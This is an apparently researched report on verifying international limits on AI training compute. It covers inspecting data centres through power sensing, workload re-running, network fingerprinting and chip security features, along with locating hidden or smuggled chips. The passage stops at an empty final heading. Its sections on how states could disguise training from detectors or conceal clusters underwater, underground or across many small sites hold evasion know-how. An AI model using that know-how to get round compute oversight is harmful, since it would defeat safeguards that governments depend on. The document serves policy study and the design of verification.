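Take an imaginary data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Its owner declares that most of the chips serve a chatbot and the rest carry out one approved training job. At half their maximum speed, the chips could perform this many operations in 30 days:

10,000 × 30 × 4.28 × 10^19 ≈ 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP

The table compares that capacity with limits from the main proposals.

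| Limit | Chip-days needed to reach it | Share of the site's month | Time if the whole site worked on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (MIRI, post-training) | 2,300 | 0.8% | 6 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI, training) | 23,000 | 8% | 2.3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (PauseAI) | 234,000 | 78% | 23 days |
| 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre) | 23 million | 78 months' worth | 6.4 years |

Inspectors would have to account for more than 92 percent of the month's chip time to rule out a run above MIRI's training cap, and more than 99 percent to rule out one above its post-training limit. They would also have to carry unexplained time forward, because a developer can continue a run from one month to the next. If 1 percent stayed unexplained every month, the unexplained computation would reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight months. Under Aguirre's cap, inspectors could tolerate much larger gaps at a single site, but they would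 have to add up the work of many sites.

A low cap also leaves inspectors little time. The whole site could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days, so inspectors who checked records at the end of the month would learn about it weeks too late. They would need to approve training in advance or use continuous sensors.

### Counting chips and talking to staff

In the first days of the month, inspectors compare the chips with the owner's list and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such visits immediately if the host country allowed them (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Inspectors would learn how many chips the site has, but not how it uses them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues review ten methods and conclude that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect forbidden training (*Verification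 methods for international AI agreements*, 2024).

People who work at the site may know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The other three are security features on the chip, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. Each layer is meant to detect violations without the others, so that a failure in one would not ruin the whole system.

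Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Wasil and colleagues cite one run by the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. But a state could put its most loyal staff on a secret project, and informing on a government is much riskier than informing on a bank.

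### Re-running the declared work

The operator also has to show that its records are true, and in 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check them for training runs. The operator keeps the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model's weights. Each chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, a short number that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal them. Inspectors match the fingerprints to the snapshots, then choose a segment of the run between two snapshots and repeat it with the declared code and data. If this reproduces the later snapshot, the operator has described that segment correctly.

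Inspectors can re-run a chatbot's answers in a similar way. Amodo Design, a British company, is working on this approach, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*. Repeating parts of a workload and comparing the outputs could confirm that a data centre is running an approved model instead of training a new one. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips don't always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation.

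Inspectors need to repeat only a small sample. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding a false record if 0.1 percent of all records were false. At the imaginary site, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take up 8 percent of the month's chip time. If the owner had recorded it as chatbot work, 37 checks would have a 95 percent chance of selecting part of it. For a run of 10^23 FLOP, inspectors would need about 385 checks for the same chance. If each check repeated one hour of one chip's work, 16 chips could do all 385 in about a day. Checking a large model spread over hundreds of chips would take more equipment.

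Neither side would want the other to control that equipment, because the operator would fear theft of its model and the inspectors would fear tampering with the results. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". The brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board suggests that the parties jointly build and guard neutral data centres.

Random checks of the records cannot find work that the operator never recorded. Inspectors therefore need a separate estimate of how much work the chips did.

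### Measuring electricity

Measuring the site's electricity use is one way to make that estimate. If the site used as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's fleet, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 11 megawatts and use roughly 8,000 megawatt-hours in a month. A 1 percent error in the monthly total would equal 3,000 chip-days, more than enough to reach MIRI's post-training limit. The real error would probably be larger, since different kinds of work use different amounts of electricity. Wasil and colleagues expect such coarse measurements to reveal only large violations.

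Rapid measurements of individual chips contain more information, because training and inference draw current in different patterns. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip hosted by Amodo Design and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work only (inference and idling), so it would flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. When he ran it continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

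Kimpson summarises two other studies from 2026 that trained detectors on examples of both training and permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector identified training with 97 percent accuracy on types of model it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari's detector used readings from the chips themselves and reached 98 percent across nine types of chip. Both detectors missed much more training when the researchers disguised it in some unfamiliar ways, catching only 43 percent in the worst case. Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the loss by adding another test.

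These results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought it would be hard to classify a state's computing work by its power use. But Kimpson tested only one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. He did not test the detector against an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to defeat it.

False alarms would also be a problem at a full-sized site. If each of the 10,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. The 8.8-hour figure is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, but a working system would still have to combine signals from many chips before triggering an investigation.

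The detector also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the alarm stayed on for almost all of the idle time, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. A corrupted recording was worse because training could then run without setting off the alarm. Inspectors can test the detector on a known training job. This test exposed one faulty version but would not have exposed every kind of corruption.

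### Recording and limiting network traffic

Inspectors can also monitor the cables between the data centre and the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would take a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving. The operator would keep the original data, and the inspectors would keep the fingerprints. The inspectors could later select some fingerprints and ask the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters would let both sides observe what the device sent to the inspectors, so the two sides would not have to trust the same processor.

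The design builds on the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would also record a site's traffic in a form the operator could not later alter. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months. The device is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. It would not prevent the work itself, and it would be useful only if inspectors were sure the building had no other connections.

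A different approach is to limit the links between chips so that a large training run becomes impractical. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Text can pass through a slow link easily, but the updates that chips exchange during pre-training are enormous. Suppose the group runs a model with a trillion weights. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 128 H100s at 25 percent efficiency would produce about 16,000 tokens a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token sent to a customer carries about 200 bytes of packaging, so the group needs to send roughly 3.2 megabytes a second. An update with two bytes for each weight would be 2 terabytes:

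2 × 10^12 ÷ (3.2 × 10^6) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

If the links between separate groups of chips were slow enough, the groups could not train a model together, because a training run involves many thousands of updates. Scher and Thiergart think operators could limit links with only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. Better methods for training over slow connections would make the limit less effective.

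The size of the group matters too. A group of 128 chips running at half their maximum speed would need about 500 years to reach Aguirre's cap but only six months to reach MIRI's. MIRI's draft treaty includes limits on links as one of several measures. It would also allow restrictions on the precision of the chips' arithmetic, since AI can use much less precise numbers than most scientific computing.

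### Security features and licences on the chip

In principle, the chip could produce the most detailed record. Secure boot lets it start only with approved software. Confidential computing protects a calculation from the rest of the machine and can certify which program was running. Baker and colleagues note that versions of both are already common because companies use them to protect against hackers.

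Free Times reports that Lucid Computing, a company of about 50 people, is building software that runs inside these protected areas. The software would check whether a chip was running a particular model or being used for training, and would tell outsiders only yes or no. The article reports no tests of Lucid's or Amodo's system and says that both depend on the inspected party's goodwill.

A state has far more resources than an ordinary hacker and physically possesses the chips. According to the United Nations brief, confidential computing may not withstand every state. If the inspecting country designed the chips, the operator would also worry about hidden access. Ilhan and colleagues concluded in a 2026 survey, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary. China already distrusts such features.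 According to Free Times, Nvidia was rebuked in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking its chips and disabling them remotely.

One alternative is to attach a separate security processor to each chip, in a case that would destroy the chip if anyone opened it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the chip could communicate with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

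Governments could also make chips stop working unless their owners renewed a licence, as in the Compute Pause Button. A licence that permitted a set number of operations would not distinguish training from inference. The imaginary chatbot might need 10^25 FLOP in a month for legal inference, ten times MIRI's cap on a training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore combine licences with restrictions on which chips can work together and which models they can run, but they concede that some of the hardware changes are not ready. Baker and colleagues warn about verification systems that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action against a site.

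### Training that consists mostly of inference

Post-training makes all of these checks harder, because in reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which looks like ordinary inference. It is training because the developer then uses the attempts to update the weights.

Suppose a post-training job takes 10^23 FLOP, four-fifths of it for generating attempts. Inspectors who counted only the weight updates would measure 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Kimpson classed a period as training only if it contained at least one complete update, so his results do not show whether current measurements could detect the generation of attempts. Limits on links would not help much with this part of the job, because the attempts are text, which takes little bandwidth to send.

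Inspectors could compare the amount of text that the chips produce with the amount that customers receive. For chips running a chatbot, the two should roughly match, and inspectors could ask why if much of the text stayed inside the company. But companies have many legitimate reasons to use models internally, such as writing code or testing for safety, and inspectors would have to read or repeat some of that work to confirm what it was. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrated on pre-training but acknowledged that future agreements might have to cover post-training and inference.

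### What each kind of rule requires

How much inspectors need to know depends on what the agreement restricts.

| Rule | What inspectors must establish at a declared site | What they could use now | What still needs development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on chips | How many chips there are, and that none have left | Visits and cameras | Secure remote tracking, if governments want fewer visits |
| Notice of large runs | That the operator announced every run above the threshold | Self-reports, cloud companies' records, interviews | Proof that no other large run took place |
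| Training cap | That every run stayed below the cap | Advance approval, interviews, shutdown in cases of doubt | Reliable ways to account for nearly all chip time |

A limit on chips is the easiest to check because inspectors can ignore what the chips compute. The United Nations brief describes a first step toward a notice rule. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large run, and cloud companies would confirm that the developer had given notice before renting out the chips. The Scientific Advisory Board considers this technically feasible. But the arrangement relies on the cloud company's honesty, which would be doubtful if the company's own government wanted to hide a run.

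Borderline cases would cause more disputes under a cap than under a notice rule. A company unsure whether its work counted could comply with a notice rule by announcing the work, but under a cap it would have to stop or persuade inspectors that the run was small enough.

### Switching the chips off

Inspectors can be much more certain about a data centre that is switched off, because it uses hardly any electricity. Under MIRI's draft, if the treaty's technical body decided it could not adequately check a site, the owner would have to turn off the AI chips, and inspectors or other approved methods would keep confirming that they stayed off. The checks would have to continue because the hypothetical site could finish a run at MIRI's cap within 2.3 days of restarting.

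The imaginary site would lose its chatbot along with its training job, and its owner would still have to pay for the chips. In a December 2026 blog post, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) argued that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, and that better verification would allow them to reopen. He says he is not an expert and used AI for much of his research, but his conclusion is consistent with the experts' estimates of readiness. A government that wants a low training cap without losing useful AI services therefore has a strong reason to fund verification technology before negotiations begin.

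### How long preparation would take

The main studies agree that inspectors could start with visits and interviews, and that most technical methods need more work.

| Study | Usable soon | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Physical inspections, immediately | Most methods, for years; one add-on for chips could take less than two |
| Wasil and colleagues (2024) | Satellites, intelligence and other methods that states already use | Methods that depend on special chips |
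| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Whistleblowers and interviews, with little preparation | Chip features, network devices and sensors, all of which states could probably defeat for now |
| United Nations (2025) | Self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify | Hardware checks between states: two years and tens of millions of dollars, or never |
| Cankaya and colleagues (2026) | None | Demonstration of a network device: a few months for a small team |

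The most optimistic experts in the United Nations brief expected large-scale production of hardware checks within two years, while the most pessimistic thought hardware could never settle such questions between states. The 2026 experiments support some of the optimism about detecting training, but none tested whether the equipment could resist tampering by a government.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible way to address every technical problem they identified. They call for pilot projects and for teams that would try to defeat the proposed systems. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, writes that a "small group of engineers" is doing the work. Free Times reports that the US government considers the tools too immature to support a treaty.

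Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because greater access can often replace missing technology. If a country let inspectors live at the site, question the staff and read the code, they would not need such sophisticated sensors. But those measures also reveal the most secrets.

### Access and secrecy

Nuclear powers have accepted very intrusive inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors lived beside an American plant in Utah. Both teams monitored the exits and could measure what came out, but they could not wander through the production halls. The network device designed by Cankaya and colleagues similarly checks what crosses the boundary without exposing everything inside.

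*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an earlier paper by the RAND study's lead author, Mauricio Baker, finds that governments worried about the cost of nuclear verification and its effects on sovereignty and on military and commercial secrets, but often agreed to it anyway. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that direct inspections of large AI data centres would cost no more than the nuclear energy inspections states already accept.

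He concludes that states could reduce the problem for AI to one they have managed before if they prepare in two ways. They would need a way to check chips without exposing models and data, and they would need to set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers they could expand quickly. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

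Inspecting chips carries a greater risk of leaking secrets than inspecting missiles. An inspector who measures a missile learns little about how to build a better one, but an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. Daley warns that inspectors could learn secrets from their measurements even without copying any files. A sealed device that gave only a yes-or-no answer would reveal much less, but both governments would have to trust it.

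Rivals could build some of that trust by testing equipment together. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Two years later, both countries ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) proposes an exchange between verification experts and argues for doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political and expect the same for AI. A joint trial at an ordinary commercial data centre would expose few secrets and show both governments how often the equipment failed.

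Baker found no known major failure by the strongest nuclear verification systems. That record rests on only a few known attempts at serious violations, and it leaves out any that were never discovered. Under earlier systems, international inspectors concentrated on the facilities that countries declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, including those in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb while under inspection.

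## Finding hidden chips and tracking new ones

A state could avoid every check on its declared data centres by training the forbidden model at a secret site. It could run a larger site without other governments noticing if it kept more chips out of the records and if outsiders found the building harder to recognise.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems. Governments have to prevent monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find undeclared existing chips. For each problem, they ask how small a forbidden run can become before a given measure stops working, and call this point the measure's enforcement breaking point. For example, satellites might find a run that needs 100,000 chips but would be little help against one that needs 100.

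Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared chips would fail first. If inspectors can't tell what monitored chips are doing, they can cut the power to the building. If governments can't keep track of new chips, they can halt production at a handful of factories. Both remedies are drastic, but they would work no matter how small the forbidden training run is. Governments have no equivalent remedy for chips in a building they don't know about. The paper considers only technical feasibility, not cost, law, sovereignty or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

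Most proposals focus more on declared chips than on hidden ones. All eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include ways to control monitored chips, but Aguirre's proposal and the Compute Pause Button include none of the measures they list for finding hidden sites.

### Recognising a data centre from outside

Large data centres are easy to spot mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks unusual. Sites with less computing capacity blend in with ordinary businesses, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

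| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled machines | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled machines like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above this size |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above this size, and millions of American businesses with similar power use |

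The paper estimates that data centres can be recognised in satellite images only if they are larger than about 10 megawatts. This figure relies on a test of a recognition program by Joshua Clymer. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real threshold could be anywhere in that range.

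Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites were in the sample. If there were 30, a program that normally missed one large site in ten would still have about a 4 percent chance of finding them all (0.9^30). They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. If a country had 100,000 large industrial buildings and the program wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings. The sample could include only known data centres, so it provides little evidence about disguised ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

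The number of chips that can be hidden from satellites will also grow as hardware improves, because satellites detect cooling equipment rather than computation. By the earlier figures for OpenAI's computing fleet, 10 megawatts powered about 5,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 9,000 two years later. If efficiency doubles from there, a building just small enough to escape notice could hold about 18,000.

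Electricity records can help identify a data centre in an ordinary-looking building. Data centres use a large, steady amount of power day and night, whereas most businesses use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 large mining sites. The electricity company would also have to share its records, and a state could keep a data centre out of them by generating its own power.

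Researchers have not yet found most of the world's AI data centres, even though companies are not usually trying to hide them. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the sites Epoch AI had found by the time of their paper held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI was looking only for the biggest sites, so a full search would find more. But it told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

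### Deliberate concealment

Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might succeed in hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult. They have little evidence on concealment and describe the range as highly uncertain.

Hiding chips on the seabed is the best-studied option and one of the least practical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents there. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, whereas a partly submerged data centre off Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026. Existing undersea cables could deliver enough power, and seawater would provide the cooling.

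The main difficulty with training on the seabed would be repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted every half hour. Technicians often fix network faults by unplugging a connector or cleaning it, which they could hardly do underwater. A state could install many spare chips and connections, but the run would cost more and take much longer.

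Other countries would struggle to find an underwater site once it was running. Currents would disperse the heat before satellites could detect it. An underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, which usually means inside the state's territorial waters. Construction would be easier to notice, since only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to use an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

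Governments already have several ways to detect underground construction, according to Scher and Thiergart. But vibration and noise sensors must be near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a whole country.

A state could also hide chips inside a declared data centre. Baker's examples are secret rooms, areas that supposedly contain no chips, and undeclared chips among the declared ones in a server room. Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem by comparing buildings with their plans, and AI inspectors could do the same. They would have a great advantage over someone searching satellite images, because they would already know which building to check.

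### Counting the chips that already exist

Governments could also look for hidden chips through sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which it had traced to named companies. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips would differ, since one of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

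The estimate is for the end of 2025, and the stock is growing quickly. An earlier edition of the data, published in January 2026, gave a total of just over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million H100-equivalents to named companies. It attributes 1.12 million of them to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to various other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

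This limit is weaker than it looks, because the uncertainty about Google's chips alone is larger than the supposed maximum. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Governments with access to the manufacturers' accounts could narrow that range considerably. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the chips and does not try to locate them. A government that planned to cheat could order a well-known company to move some of its chips before inspectors arrived.

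The recorded buyer may not have the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips in alleged smuggling cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of about 530,000. It then multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the first method assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling. Epoch AI chose that rate, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate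 fraud.

An audit can reveal that chips are unaccounted for. In one of the alleged cases, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the others went to China.

Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, since selling them inside China is legal. If China joined an agreement, it could find and declare many of them, or it could cheat by concealing several hundred thousand chips that do not appear under Chinese names in American sales records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that estimates of China's total vary widely, and recommends that cloud companies identify their customers.

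AI Futures Project is more optimistic about tracing chips. It thinks the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly with customer records from Nvidia and TSMC, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The other 1.5 percent would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than half of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already moved to China.

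AI Futures Project nevertheless estimates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. The same chips could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about 39 days, so whether the gap is acceptable depends on what an agreement is meant to prevent. AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* describes the modelling of secret projects as a best guess and notes that team members had different intuitions about it.

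### Following new chips from the factory

If every new chip went to a monitored site, the search for existing chips would have to succeed only once, because a hidden stock could not grow. The stock would gradually shrink as chips failed without being replaced. This shrinkage would help only if the agreement lasted for years, because a state with a large hidden stock could finish a forbidden run long before many of the chips wore out.

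New chips are easier to track because they all pass through a few companies. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC dominates the production of logic chips. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten say no other company can match its scale and quality. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in frontier AI chips.

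The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recommends monitoring the supply chain from the production of memory and processors through packaging, testing and server assembly. TSMC makes most AI chips with its five-nanometre family of processes, which probably only two or three factories support. Those factories also make phone chips, but inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

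Monitoring several stages of production would let inspectors check the figures from one stage against those from another. An H100 uses five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a packaging plant that received five million stacks should be able to account for about a million chips. If the plant claimed that 1 percent of the stacks were defective and inspectors never saw them, it could have diverted enough memory for 10,000 chips. A hidden data centre becomes hard to find at about that size, so inspectors would need to check the rejected stacks as well as the finished chips.

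If tracking failed and governments halted chip production instead, they would need to inspect the factories to confirm that these had closed or switched to other products. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible at present. It would become more feasible if better methods let a state train a dangerous model on fewer or simpler chips. Even then, they expect the factory to be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

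### China's own production

China complicates this arrangement because it has its own factories and chip designers. In the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI. That comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which may overstate how useful they are in practice. It also reflects a pause in Nvidia's official exports. In August 2025, *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had delayed a model, officially because of difficulties with Huawei's chips.

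China's production of AI chips was still fairly small at the beginning of 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that a new American export policy would let Chinese customers buy just under a million of Nvidia's H200 chips. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year, so their expected output was below 500,000.

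400,000 chips as fast as an H100 could repeat one of the largest runs of 2025 in about a month. Governments therefore could not rely only on watching TSMC and its suppliers. Inspectors would also need access to SMIC's factories, and to Chinese producers of memory and packaging if they began to supply AI chips in quantity.

### Checking where chips are

Governments could also track chips after delivery. American agencies have already put secret trackers in some shipments of AI hardware to learn whether the hardware ended up in China.

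A chip could also help to confirm its own location. A server in a known place sends it a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds:

300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km at most

Using several servers could narrow down a chip's location, although delays in real networks make the result less precise. The method might show whether a chip had left the country, but not whether it was in the right building. Scher and Thiergart consider location tracking fairly straightforward, but warn that owners could tamper with current chips or falsify satellite-navigation signals. If a chip stopped replying, inspectors would at least have a reason to visit.

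The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. The Institute for Progress asks Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, to close gaps in the rules on chips, and it wants the bureau to track sales. Such American rules would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

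### Training spread over many small sites

A state could spread its chips over many small hidden sites rather than one large one, and train a model across them over the internet. MIRI's draft treaty forbids this, but each site could stay below the 16-chip limit, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a second limit to make this harder. An unmonitored site could have no more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites, because each could hold fewer chips.

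The change in the number of sites probably matters more, since a determined government could afford to pay double. If each site had a one in 10,000 chance of being discovered in a year, the chance of at least one discovery that year would be about 33 percent with 4,000 sites and about 86 percent with 20,000. These numbers are invented, and finding one site would not necessarily lead inspectors to the rest.

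MIRI expects a real operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and considers it highly unlikely that a state could keep this secret. Its estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs than anyone has attempted. If developers found more efficient ways to train over slow connections, a state might need fewer sites, which would make the project easier to hide.

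Satellites would be almost useless for finding sites this small. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers and records of who has had each chip since it left the factory could still expose the project.

### Informants, inspections and intelligence

A large secret project needs builders, electricians, engineers and suppliers, and any of them might reveal a site that looks ordinary from the air. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this way of finding sites to work less well for small ones, which employ fewer people and produce fewer documents.

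Suppliers may also unintentionally reveal undeclared data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips. Baker and colleagues suggest searching suppliers' public statements and private records for signs of these sites, and Wasil and colleagues would add customs data on important components. A state that made all the parts itself would leave fewer clues, so the method would probably work better against smaller countries than against China or the United States.

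An informant or a stolen document can answer questions that satellites cannot, as the discovery of Syria's secret nuclear reactor shows. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images, but its outer walls hid its purpose. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, which showed a reactor similar to a North Korean one. Israel bombed the site that September, when construction was nearly finished. The purpose of a data centre would be harder to identify, even from interior photographs, because servers look much the same whatever they are computing.

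Governments need a right to investigate their suspicions. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China could inspect suspicious sites or choose sites at random. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member request a short-notice inspection of another. But no member used this right in the convention's first 25 years, even though governments accused one another of violations. A government may hesitate because an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass it, and because explaining its suspicion could expose a spy. Random inspections avoid both problems, but they are unlikely to find one hidden building in a large country.

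Intelligence agencies could do some of this work before any treaty exists. The Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing power abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten say the true lower limit on detection is hard to estimate because the public doesn't know how small a site intelligence agencies could find.

### Which secret runs governments could catch

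The number of chips a cheater must hide depends on the training cap and on how quickly it wants to finish training. The table is based on chips running at half their maximum speed, as in the earlier breakout estimates.

| Forbidden run | Chips needed to finish in a year | Chips needed to finish in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's cap) | 64 | 260 |
| 10^25 FLOP (PauseAI's cap) | 640 | 2,600 |
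| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (among the largest runs of 2025) | 32,000 | 130,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre's cap) | 64,000 | 260,000 |

Governments would have a reasonable chance of detecting a run above Aguirre's cap. A state that wanted to finish in three months would have to hide about 260,000 chips, well above the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to conceal at one site. If it could wait a year, it would need only 64,000, which is within that range. But it would have to keep the project secret for longer, giving informants more time to come forward.

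Under PauseAI's cap, the same state could finish within three months at a site too small for satellites to recognise reliably, even if it didn't try to hide the building. Better training methods would make the required site smaller each year.

MIRI's cap would leave governments almost entirely dependent on chip records and informants. A cheater could finish a prohibited training run in a year with 64 chips, about one in every 300,000 of the H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. No estimate of the existing stock is nearly that precise. Governments might still deter a company or a small country with frequent inspections and rewards for informants, but they could not be confident that the United States or China had declared every group of 64 chips.

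## Response to violations, ending the limits, and whether states would sign

After finding a forbidden training run, other governments would have to halt it, punish the state responsible or protect themselves from the finished model, and they might have only days to do so. Governments would also want to know in advance when the limits would end, since few would sign an agreement they could never leave.

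### What other governments could do

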